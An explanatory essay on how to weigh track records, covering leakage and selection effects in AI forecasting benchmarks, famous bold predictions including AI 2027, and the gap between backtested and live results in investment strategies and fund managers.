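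Leaked answers to a few questions can reverse a close comparison. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot. On 177 past questions, the bot's Brier score was 0.0934 and the human crowd's was 0.0952 (lower is better). Knowing the answers to 2% of the questions would produce a lead that size. The bot's score also included a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't get. Without it, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

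The Center for AI Safety tried to prevent leaks by filtering out articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues reply that some leaks will get through, and that even a successful filter can give the model an advantage. If a newspaper has updated an article that originally pointed to the wrong answer, the filter removes the article, and the model never sees the misleading version that a forecaster would have read at the time. Another group of developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results in its own backtest. It also tested its system on 64 open questions, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

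Backtests are still useful for improving a bot, because a developer can rerun the same questions after every change. But a developer who tries 200 versions and reports the best score has the same problem as the researcher with 200 investment rules, and can only find out how good the chosen version is by testing it on new questions.

Even without leaks, developers could still gamble for first place, as human contestants do. If most answers on a benchmark depend on one evenly balanced election, a bot that treats one candidate's win as certain has a 50% chance of an excellent score, while one that treats the race as even is sure to get a mediocre score.

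### Are AI models now as good as superforecasters?

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids most of these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. As with the Pros, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

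The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters gave them once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a limitation.

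Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the current market price or crowd forecast. A bot can therefore get a respectable score by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price they were shown and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found that 442 had done worse and none had done better.

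Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, came close. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their title before they saw any of these questions. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was leading the same benchmark. Dominus's data include the results that put it in the lead, so only the questions that resolved after July are a fresh test of the system.

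### The AI that won the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest in which people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours developing the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

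The article mentions "hundreds of entrants" but not how many were AIs, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose 50 equally skilled entrants answered enough questions to have a realistic chance. AIs would have about a 5% chance of taking at least three of the top five places if ten of those entrants were AIs, and a 50% chance if 25 were.

The number of seasons matters too, because a first win would have made the news whenever it happened. AIs had competed in at least four earlier seasons. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the chance had been 15% in all five seasons, the chance of at least one AI win would have been 56%.

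The earlier results do suggest progress. The best AI came 25th and eighth in two seasons of 2025, then third in spring 2026. But these three places and the later win went to bots from four different developers, so nobody could have got all four results by choosing one bot at the start. Partway through the summer season, four of spring's top ten, two humans and two AIs, were in the top ten again. If about 50 regular entrants were equally skilled, we would expect two to repeat by chance. This is some evidence of lasting skill, but one bot that had done well in spring had fallen to 40th.

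Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AIs when the article appeared. The 2024 version of that contest included all the questions from the equivalent contest with humans. If it still does, the two results rest partly on the same questions, so the lead among AIs isn't the strong support that a lead on different questions would be.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, compares such results to exhibition matches. The strongest human forecasters may not have entered, and the scoring rewards keeping forecasts up to date, which is easier for a bot than for someone with a job. A client who wants a single forecast a year ahead would learn little from who won a four-month contest.

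According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at that startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it was selected from the results of everyone who has ever traded there. Preseen did not finish in the Cup's top five that season.

### What newer tests need to measure

More recent claims go further than the spring comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also says that AI has drawn level, and mentions the Cup. Neither adds a new test against a team of professionals. Metaculus's spring comparison still appears to be the latest such test with a bot team chosen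 on separate questions. Developers keep improving their bots, so its result may already understate what the best ones can do.

Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. A government might want to know how a policy would change the crime rate, which requires forecasting the rate both with and without the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions like these about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there believed that AIs had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

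The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the human forecasts from 2024. Anyone who wants to use the new round to judge a particular AI system should name the system before the first question resolves, because the leaderboard already has hundreds of entries and one of them will always be on top.

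## Weigh a reputation that rests on a few bold predictions

Many well-known experts, such as an economist who foresaw a crash, owe their reputation to one or two calls, whereas every serious entrant on a forecasting leaderboard has answered a long list of questions. Being one of the few people to make such a call is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because people who often predict extreme events will correctly predict more of them, even if their judgement is poor.

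Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, meaning low average accuracy over many forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who considers all the available information seldom predicts one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to the signals they receive predict extreme outcomes more often.

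An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose annual inflation follows a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each year, two forecasters receive separate hints, each equal to the true figure plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. Because the error varies as much as inflation itself, the best forecast is halfway between the hint and 2%. Given a hint of 5%, a careful forecaster therefore predicts 3.5%, while a hasty one repeats the hint and predicts 5%.

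The hasty forecaster's average squared error is 1, twice the careful forecaster's. But in a year when inflation reaches 4.5%, there is a 69% chance that the hasty forecaster predicted more than 4%, compared with 7% for the careful one. Over 1,000 years, the hasty forecaster would predict more than 4% about 79 times and be right about 14 times. The careful forecaster would predict it about twice. A journalist looking for someone who predicted the high inflation will therefore usually find the hasty forecaster.

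The other 65 predictions don't hurt the hasty forecaster's reputation if nobody checks them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes worthwhile. Selective checking also hurts good forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecast when the strawberries run out by midday. Demand on such days is unusually high, so even a well-made forecast will tend to look too low.

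### The Wall Street Journal's economists

Denrell and Fang tested their argument on three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's expert panel. According to Daily Speculations, a markets website that criticised the study, the forecasts ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an outcome or forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53.

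Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, while the other experts missed by 17.4%. The most accurate forecasters overall were closest to the conventional view. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the final period after correctly predicting high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

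Denrell chose both people after seeing the results, so their stories may exaggerate the pattern. The correlation is better evidence because it includes the whole panel. Daily Speculations objects that the correlation would arise by chance, since anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will have large average errors. That is true, but it supports Denrell and Fang's argument, because such a person will also correctly predict more of the extreme outcomes.

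The website's complaint about the short period is more serious. Over three years, the same few surprises affected everyone's record. The 20% cut-off also seems low for this purpose. When an interest rate is near 1%, as short-term American rates were in 2003, a forecast of 1.25% counts as extreme even though it implies only a small change. The study is therefore weaker evidence about people who predict crashes than about economists who stray from the consensus. However, Denrell and Fang also found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments.

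Some of the bold forecasts may have been deliberate. Denrell says he used the newspaper's panel because its members had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce studied the panel's forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Independent forecasters may gain more from publicity. Mitchell and Pearce also found that most of the panel could not beat a random walk, which in effect forecasts no change.

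### Are the very best performers less skilled than those just below them?

In a simple model where a score is skill plus luck and both follow bell curves, the person with the highest score also has the highest expected skill. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that this can stop being true at the very top.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post that explains the work, describes one of their models, in which simulated people go through repeated trials and each success makes the next more likely. If this effect is strong, the people with the most successes have less skill on average than those with somewhat fewer. Denrell explains that extreme performance is a sign that earlier successes made later ones more likely. For instance, a novel that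 sells ten million copies probably benefited from early sales that led to later ones, and a lucky first week could have started this.

Their other model uses random noise. Suppose half of all performers work in a stable market, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half in a volatile one, where it is 3. Skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both markets. An observer sees everyone's score but doesn't know who works where.

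| Observed score | Share of these performers from the volatile market | Their average skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

People who score 4 are less skilled on average than people who score 2, because nearly all the people who score 4 come from the market where luck matters most. Above 4, average skill rises again, but only slowly. Within each market, a higher score indicates higher skill, so the reversal disappears if the observer learns which market each person works in. Someone comparing a venture capitalist with a bond trader should therefore first rank each against others in their own profession.

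Denrell and Liu say the result depends on whether skill alone could produce an extreme performance or luck is required. Denrell gives the Olympic 100 metres as a case where skill is enough, because nobody can qualify by luck. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, trace the problem to luck with a long tail, meaning that enormous strokes of luck are more common than a bell curve would suggest. The average skill of the survivors can then rise at first and later fall as selection continues.

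Real careers show a weaker effect than these models predict. *A normative theory of luck* contrasts Denrell and Liu's result with older models in which expected skill levels off. Oikofuge describes a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol that compared 49,000 Swedish men's earnings with their scores on a military test of cognitive ability. Ability rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then stayed level, with a slight dip at the very top. The test didn't measure motivation, creativity or social skills, which also affect how well people do their jobs. An employer could reasonably conclude that first place is little better evidence of skill than tenth place in a field where luck plays a large part, but not that the tenth-placed candidate is better.

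### How much should one correct call count?

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, makes it possible to put a number on a bold call. Suppose 5% of forecasters have real insight and call a given surprise half the time, while the others call it 5% of the time. Among 1,000 forecasters, 25 of the 50 with insight will make the call, and so will about 48 of the other 950. The chance that someone who made it has insight is

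(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 34%

One correct call raises the probability that the forecaster has insight from 5% to 34%, but the forecaster was still probably lucky. A second correct call, independent of the first, raises it to 84%, because about 12 or 13 people with insight will have made both calls, compared with only two or three of the others.

Denrell is harsher, and says even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than not. He could be right if the calls aren't independent. Suppose nine-tenths of the forecasters without insight never predict a surprise, while the remaining tenth expect upheaval everywhere and call half of all surprises. The group as a whole still calls 5% of them, so the probability after one correct call is still 34%. A second correct call leaves it at 34%, because everyone who made the first was equally likely to make the second.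 About 24 of the people who expect upheaval will make both calls, compared with 12 or 13 of those with insight.

Questions on which nothing unusual happened can help distinguish people who expect upheaval from people with insight. Suppose the first group raises a false alarm on half of these questions and the second on 5%. In the version with independent calls, assume everyone raises a false alarm on 5% of them.

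| Evidence about the forecaster | Chance of insight if calls are independent | Chance of insight if some people always expect upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| One correct bold call | 34% | 34% |
| Two correct bold calls | 84% | 34% |
| Two correct bold calls and no false alarm on four uneventful questions | 84% | 87% |

If some people always expect upheaval, a forecaster's answers to the four dull questions are better evidence of skill than the second success. The forecaster's admirers are unlikely to mention those answers, so a client has to ask for them.

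Most real cases fall between the two columns, but predictions that follow from one general outlook are closer to the second. Someone who believed in 2020 that AI would advance quickly would probably have predicted both better chatbots and heavy spending on data centres. Getting both right would be only slightly better evidence of insight than getting one right. A correct prediction about AI and another about an election would be stronger evidence.

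### A famous AI forecast and its sequel

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier reviewed the evidence from the Good Judgment Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could have mistaken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after it came out. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote a sequel, AI 2027.

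Kokotajlo's original essay has a clear date and a full text, so nobody can accuse him of rewriting his prediction. But readers chose which essay from 2021 to celebrate after they knew what had happened. Suppose each comparable essay had a 5% chance of looking this good by luck. The chance that at least one did would be 23% with five such essays, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. Nobody seems to have counted how many people published something similar. Kokotajlo's essay is detailed enough that 5% may be too high, though many of the details belong to one story about rapid progress and so aren't independent successes.

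Other dated forecasts give some idea of the pool. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews a much less famous timeline, whose author gives himself "probably D" for predicting that a post written mostly by AI would become popular on the forum LessWrong in 2022. A better-known miss is the "bio anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive. In a retrospective quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander credits her with roughly foreseeing the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and he puts the actual figure at 200%.

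AI 2027 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo than the essay that made him famous, because he was already well known when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In February 2026, he and his co-author Eli Lifland graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The project later revised this estimate upwards. It also judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

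| Subject | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The two men graded their own work and had some freedom in how to do it. They got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging the 15 directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. It would have been better to fix the method in advance, but they didn't choose the most flattering figure.

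The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was harder to grade. Progress was 1.04 times the pace implied by a central version of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so the lower figure is the fairer grade for the forecast itself. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research is also low, but the graders explain in a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this is mostly because they now think they overestimated the starting level. The score is therefore a poor measure of how fast the speedup changed afterwards.

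Some of the other successful predictions were easy. The scenario describes companies training AI to follow a written specification, and the graders acknowledge that companies were already doing this when they published the scenario.

A score of 65% is hard to judge without a rival forecast. If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, AI 2027 overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who had predicted half AI 2027's pace would have been closer, underestimating progress by a factor of 1.3. On this measure, AI 2027 beats only those sceptics who expected less than about 42% of its pace. Plenty probably did, but few wrote down numbers.

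Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a forecasting survey from the start of 2025 that allows a partial comparison. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, so they were also too optimistic about coding. However, they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, while AI 2027's forecast for the top company was within about 10% of the actual figure.

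### Have "the AI people" been right a lot?

Dylan Matthews makes a broader case for trusting forecasters like these in his 2026 essay "The AI people have been right a lot". In 2015, as a journalist, he attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He left worried that speculation about AI was distracting them from helping the world's poorest people. He now thinks that worry was a serious mistake. The people he met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of its AI, Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

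Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to at the conference, and the three he names all became prominent, so his sample consists of people he recalled after their success was known. All three succeeded by betting their careers on the same idea, that AI would matter enormously, which makes their record closer to one correct prediction than to three. Judging that record also requires looking at other groups that expected technology to transform the world. Matthews mentions one, the Extropians, an earlier futurist movement whose predictions went badly wrong.

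His better evidence is a set of predictions that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. He found them very accurate, except for their estimates of AI companies' revenue, which were much too low. The predictions were dated, had a short deadline and covered more than one question. Cotra's earlier miss on algorithms belongs in her record too, but she underestimated progress there, so it doesn't suggest that she habitually exaggerates.

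Matthews still doubts predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, for example, but would now listen to the argument instead of dismissing it. That seems reasonable even if the group's record counts as only one bold prediction, because a rise from 5% to 34% is enough to justify listening.

One critic who replied to the essay accepted that the AI safety community had been right about AI progress, but doubted that it had made AI any safer. Companies might have studied how their models work anyway, because customers want reliable products. Another reply suggested that early safety advocates may even have intensified the race by helping to create leading AI companies. Defenders pointed to government safety institutes and independent testing organisations that the community had helped to staff. A good forecasting record can't settle this dispute, since people can predict a problem correctly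 and still respond to it badly.

When a reputation may rest on remembered successes, the simplest check is to grade every prediction. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a widely read 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It judges three to be on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Neither tally measures skill by itself, because authors can choose easy predictions, but anyone could ask a rival to forecast the same list for comparison.

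Bold forecasters also have a better case in AI than they did among the Wall Street Journal's economists, among whom those near the consensus were the most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert has substantially underestimated AI progress. Several underestimates may come from one surprise, though, and AI 2027 overestimated progress. On the evidence so far, a reader would do best to expect progress somewhere between the median expert's forecast and AI 2027's.

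Most of these forecasters expect further rapid progress, so it would not show which of them has the best judgement. Their disagreements will be more useful. For example, when Kokotajlo and Lifland graded AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median date for AI to fully automate coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

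## Compare backtested and later results in investment

It may take years to learn which AI forecasters were right, but investors get new results every trading day. Banks have long used past returns to sell investment strategies, and pension plans have long hired managers with good records, so researchers can compare thousands of these selections with their later results.

### Why the best backtest looks so good

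Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. It is the average return above what a safe investment pays, divided by the standard deviation of those extra returns. If a fund earns 8% a year on average, government bills pay 3%, and the standard deviation of the extra returns is 10 percentage points, the Sharpe ratio is (8 − 3)/10, or 0.5.

The measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no merit varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T over T years. Multiplying this by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws gives the average Sharpe ratio of the best of N worthless strategies.

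| Independent strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, five-year backtest | Best Sharpe ratio, ten-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.02 |

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) describes a sales pitch in which a pension fund or similar investor sees five years of backtested returns with a Sharpe ratio above 1. The best of just 50 independent strategies with no merit would, on average, have a Sharpe ratio of about 1 over five years.

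A computer can try 50 strategies almost instantly. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, give the example of buying shares on one fixed day of the month and selling them on another. The choice of days alone allows 435 versions. These versions aren't all independent, but the researcher can also vary the shares, their weights and the period.

### Combining signals that did well in the past

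Combining several past winners can produce an even more impressive backtest than picking the best one. Many investment products choose stocks by combining signals, which are facts about companies that might predict their returns. The MSCI Quality Index, for example, combines high return on equity, steady earnings growth and low debt.

A researcher could test a useless signal, such as the number of letters in a company's name. She would buy whichever group happened to do better in the past, long names or short, and bet against the other, so the signal would have a good past record either way. If she did this with nine more useless signals and combined all ten, the lucky gains would remain while the ups and downs partly cancelled out, making the result look both profitable and steady.

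Researchers usually test such a strategy with a t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. This is roughly the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A result normally counts as significant if the t-statistic is above about 2. (The threshold is higher than the earlier 1.64 because a researcher who can bet for or against a signal has two ways to get lucky.)

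*Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that this threshold is far too low for combined signals. By its formulas, combining the ten useless signals would produce an average t-statistic of about 2.5, even though the researcher didn't discard any of them. If she tested 20 signals and kept the best ten, the average would be about 4.

These formulas assume that the signals' returns are independent and follow a bell curve. Novy-Marx also tested 10,000 sets of random signals on actual US stock returns from July 1993 to December 2014. He combined the best-performing signals in each set and found the t-statistic that only 5% of these worthless combinations exceeded. This threshold was almost 4 for the best three of 10 signals, almost 5 for the best three of 20 and almost 7 for the best seven of 100.

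The threshold can exceed 7 if the researcher also gives more weight to the signals with the strongest past returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a single useless signal chosen in advance would have a t-statistic that extreme only about once in 400 billion tries. An investor therefore can't learn much about how much searching went into a strategy by counting the signals in its final version. Novy-Marx calculates that combining the best three of 20 signals requires about the same threshold as choosing the single best of 1,250.

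Novy-Marx's simulation used only signals designed to be worthless, so it can't show how many real strategies are worthless. He doesn't object to combining signals that each have good evidence behind them, but he advises judging each signal's contribution separately, because a good backtest of the combination is not evidence that its parts work.

### What happened after launch

Three large comparisons show how backtested strategies did once investors could buy them.

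| Strategies | Backtest | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| 215 strategies from investment banks | Median Sharpe ratio 1.20 | 0.31 |
| All exchange-traded funds launched in the US from 1993 to 2014 | Average yearly excess return about 5% | About 0% |
| 1,694 strategies from ten financial institutions | Average return 4.1% in the year before launch | 1.0% in the year after |

The figures in the first row come from LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, which summarizes *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016). The typical strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% from backtest to live performance, and more complex strategies tended to fall further. We would expect this if designers had tried many versions, because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust.

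Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) explains that the researchers started with about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 that had enough data. If banks quickly withdrew some strategies that failed, those strategies might not have had enough data to be included, and the true fall from backtested to later performance would be larger than the one measured.

The second row is from a 2015 study that Bailey and López de Prado cite. The funds in that row follow an index, a fixed set of rules for choosing investments. The median time between creating an index and launching a fund based on it fell from almost three years in 2000 to 77 days in 2011, so buyers had very few real results to examine.

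Liu's study, in the third row, includes the most strategies of the three and examines most closely why returns fell. It covers rule-based strategies that banks and asset managers sold to large investors from 2009 to 2025. Liu scaled each strategy's returns to the same level of risk, so the averages of 4.1% and 1.0% correspond to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10.

A strategy whose backtested return was 10 points higher than another's earned only about 1.4 points more after launch. Liu then compared each strategy's later return with the average for similar strategies, such as others that bet on price trends continuing. On this measure, the same 10-point advantage predicted only about 0.3 points of extra return. Liu concludes that a good backtest mostly shows that this type of strategy was doing well at the time, and is weak evidence that the particular strategy is better than its rivals. Liu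 seems to have scaled the first set of later returns to a common level of risk but not the second, which would somewhat exaggerate the drop from 1.4 to 0.3 points if the strategies' usual risk was below that level.

The best backtests fell furthest after launch mostly because they had been the luckiest, but this regression to the mean doesn't explain the whole pattern. In a simple version of Liu's analysis, each extra point of return before launch was associated with an extra fall of 0.80 points afterwards. In simulations where only noise changed at launch, the figure was 0.70 to 0.74.

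The launched strategies' overall average fell from 4.1% before launch to 1.0% after it, which suggests that the institutions selected strategies with good backtests, although markets may also have become less favourable. Regression to the mean among the launched strategies can't explain this fall. If the institutions had ignored past returns when choosing what to launch, good and bad luck would have roughly cancelled out in the average both before and after launch.

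Launch timing may have contributed too. Liu divided the strategies into fifths according to how well similar strategies had been doing before launch. Returns rose by about 0.8 points after launch in the fifth where similar strategies had done worst, and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths where they had done best. This explanation needs confirmation because the margins of error are wide and the sign of a coefficient in one of Liu's regressions seems to contradict it.

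The data don't include strategies that the institutions tested but never launched, which are the ones a buyer would most like to see. They also leave out trading costs, so they probably overstate what investors earned. Liu's employer, an asset manager, supplied the data under a licence that prevents others from checking them freely.

### Do successful managers stay ahead?

Past results might predict the performance of human managers better than that of fixed rules, because managers can adapt when conditions change. Handy and Meksi tested this on commodity trading advisers, firms that trade futures contracts for clients. They used an index of the 20 largest advisers open to new investors. Each January from 2000 to 2021, they picked the top one, three and five by return relative to risk over the previous three years.

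They then calculated two records for the same picks, one joining the returns from the year before each pick and the other joining those from the year after. The first was far above the index, while the second was below it. Following only the top adviser gave the worst results. The groups of three and five stayed closer to the index, because one adviser's bad year affected them less.

In January 2016, for example, the three portfolios had gained between 3.3% and 18.3% over the previous year. Over the next year, they lost between 2.4% and 7.1%. Handy and Meksi chose this year as an illustration, so the full record is better evidence. Using each year's own list of advisers also avoided survivorship bias. That bias would otherwise have been serious, because 61% of the advisers on the 2000 list later went out of business.

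The test has only 22 selections, all made in January, so a few bad years could account for much of the top adviser's poor record. The paper doesn't report a margin of error. Its authors also work for a firm that spreads clients' money across many advisers, so the conclusion that investors should diversify suits their business.

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied actual decisions by 3,400 sponsors of pension and similar plans from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had earned large excess returns (returns above a benchmark), but on average these managers earned no positive excess returns after being hired. LeCompte gives figures from a 2006 draft, which covered 8,204 hiring decisions. In that draft, managers of US shares had excess returns of 12.0% before being hired and 0.7% afterwards.

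This fall alone doesn't show that sponsors chose badly, because other managers might have done worse. Goyal and Wahal therefore looked at cases where a sponsor replaced one manager with another. If the sponsors had kept the managers they fired, they would have earned about the same. The comparison is imperfect because sponsors fire managers for reasons besides poor returns, but it suggests that switching to a manager with a better record didn't help.

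In a 2020 draft, the follow-up *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz) compared the firms that sponsors chose between 2002 and 2017 to manage $1.6 trillion with the other firms they could have chosen. The chosen firms went on to earn significantly less than the others. This result deserves some caution because the abstract of the 2024 version doesn't repeat it. That abstract reports that personal connections influenced hiring about as much as past performance did, and that connected firms didn't earn higher returns.

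The managers may still have been skilled. Suppose a manager can find $10 million of extra profit a year, however much money she manages. With $100 million from clients, she beats the market by 10 percentage points. Her record attracts more clients, and with $1 billion she beats it by only one point. Her fees may take all of that, leaving new clients with no gain even though she is as skilled as before. A forecast, by contrast, doesn't become less accurate when more clients read it, unless they trade on it.

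### What venture investors could see at the time

Venture capital firms invest in young companies, most of which fail or return little, while a few return many times the original investment. Of all investors, these firms have results most like those of research funders, and they are the main exception to the pattern so far. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) cite an earlier study that found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between the returns of a firm's successive venture funds. They say such persistence is almost non-existent among mutual funds and hedge funds.

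There are reasons to expect a difference. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, by Korteweg and Sorensen, points out that firms raise private funds several years apart, so investors can't add large sums after every good result. Some investors may also learn about a firm's skill before others do, because a fund's true returns are known only at the end of its life.

That delay creates a problem for studies of persistence. Suppose a firm raises its first fund in 2005 and its second in 2009, and the first fund sells its last company in 2017. A researcher in 2018 can compare the two funds' final returns, but an investor in 2009 had to rely on the first fund's interim results, which depended partly on estimates of what its unsold companies were worth.

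Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) calculated persistence both ways in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* They studied 1,408 US venture funds and 929 buyout funds, all of which began investing between 1984 and 2015. Buyout funds buy established companies, usually with borrowed money. The data came from investors' own accounts, so managers couldn't hide a bad fund by refusing to report it.

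| Type of fund | Judged by the previous fund's latest or final results | Judged by its results when investors had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Strong persistence, with smaller differences after 2000 | Persistence remains, but is weaker after 2000 |
| Buyout | Weaker persistence among top funds after 2000 | No significant persistence after 2000 |

After 2000, an investor who picked buyout managers from the top quarter, using the information available when managers were raising money, would have done about as well as one who picked from the bottom quarter, with any difference small enough to be chance. Ranking managers by the final results of their earlier funds seems to work better, but investors didn't have those results when they had to choose.

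One reason is that interim results are only a moderate guide to final ones. Suppose the correlation between successive funds' final results is 0.5, and the correlation between a fund's interim and final results is 0.6. If interim results help predict the next fund's final results only because they help predict the current fund's, their correlation with the next fund's final results is just 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Managers also tend to avoid raising money when their current fund looks weak, so investors compare funds that mostly look good, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

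The venture result is good evidence that investors can benefit from past records, but the newest funds in the study, from 2013 to 2015, had turned less than 30% of their value into cash by the end of 2020. Harris and colleagues got similar results when they left out post-2012 funds. They also had the previous fund's results for only 765 of the venture funds, because the investors in their data hadn't invested in every fund.

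### Is it skill or better deals?

Persistence in venture capital could mean that some firms are better at choosing companies or helping them grow, or that early success brings a firm better companies to choose from. Nanda and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at individual investments. They studied 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where co-author Samila works. They checked which companies had gone public by 2016, since public offerings produce many of the industry's largest profits.

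About 20% of the investments led to a public offering. For each additional public offering among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher. A firm with four public offerings in its first ten investments was therefore 20 points ahead of a firm with two at that stage, but only about 3.2 points ahead on later investments.

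About half of the remaining lead came from where and when firms invested. The effect of an early success fell by about half when Nanda and colleagues compared investments in the same industry, state, year and stage of company growth.

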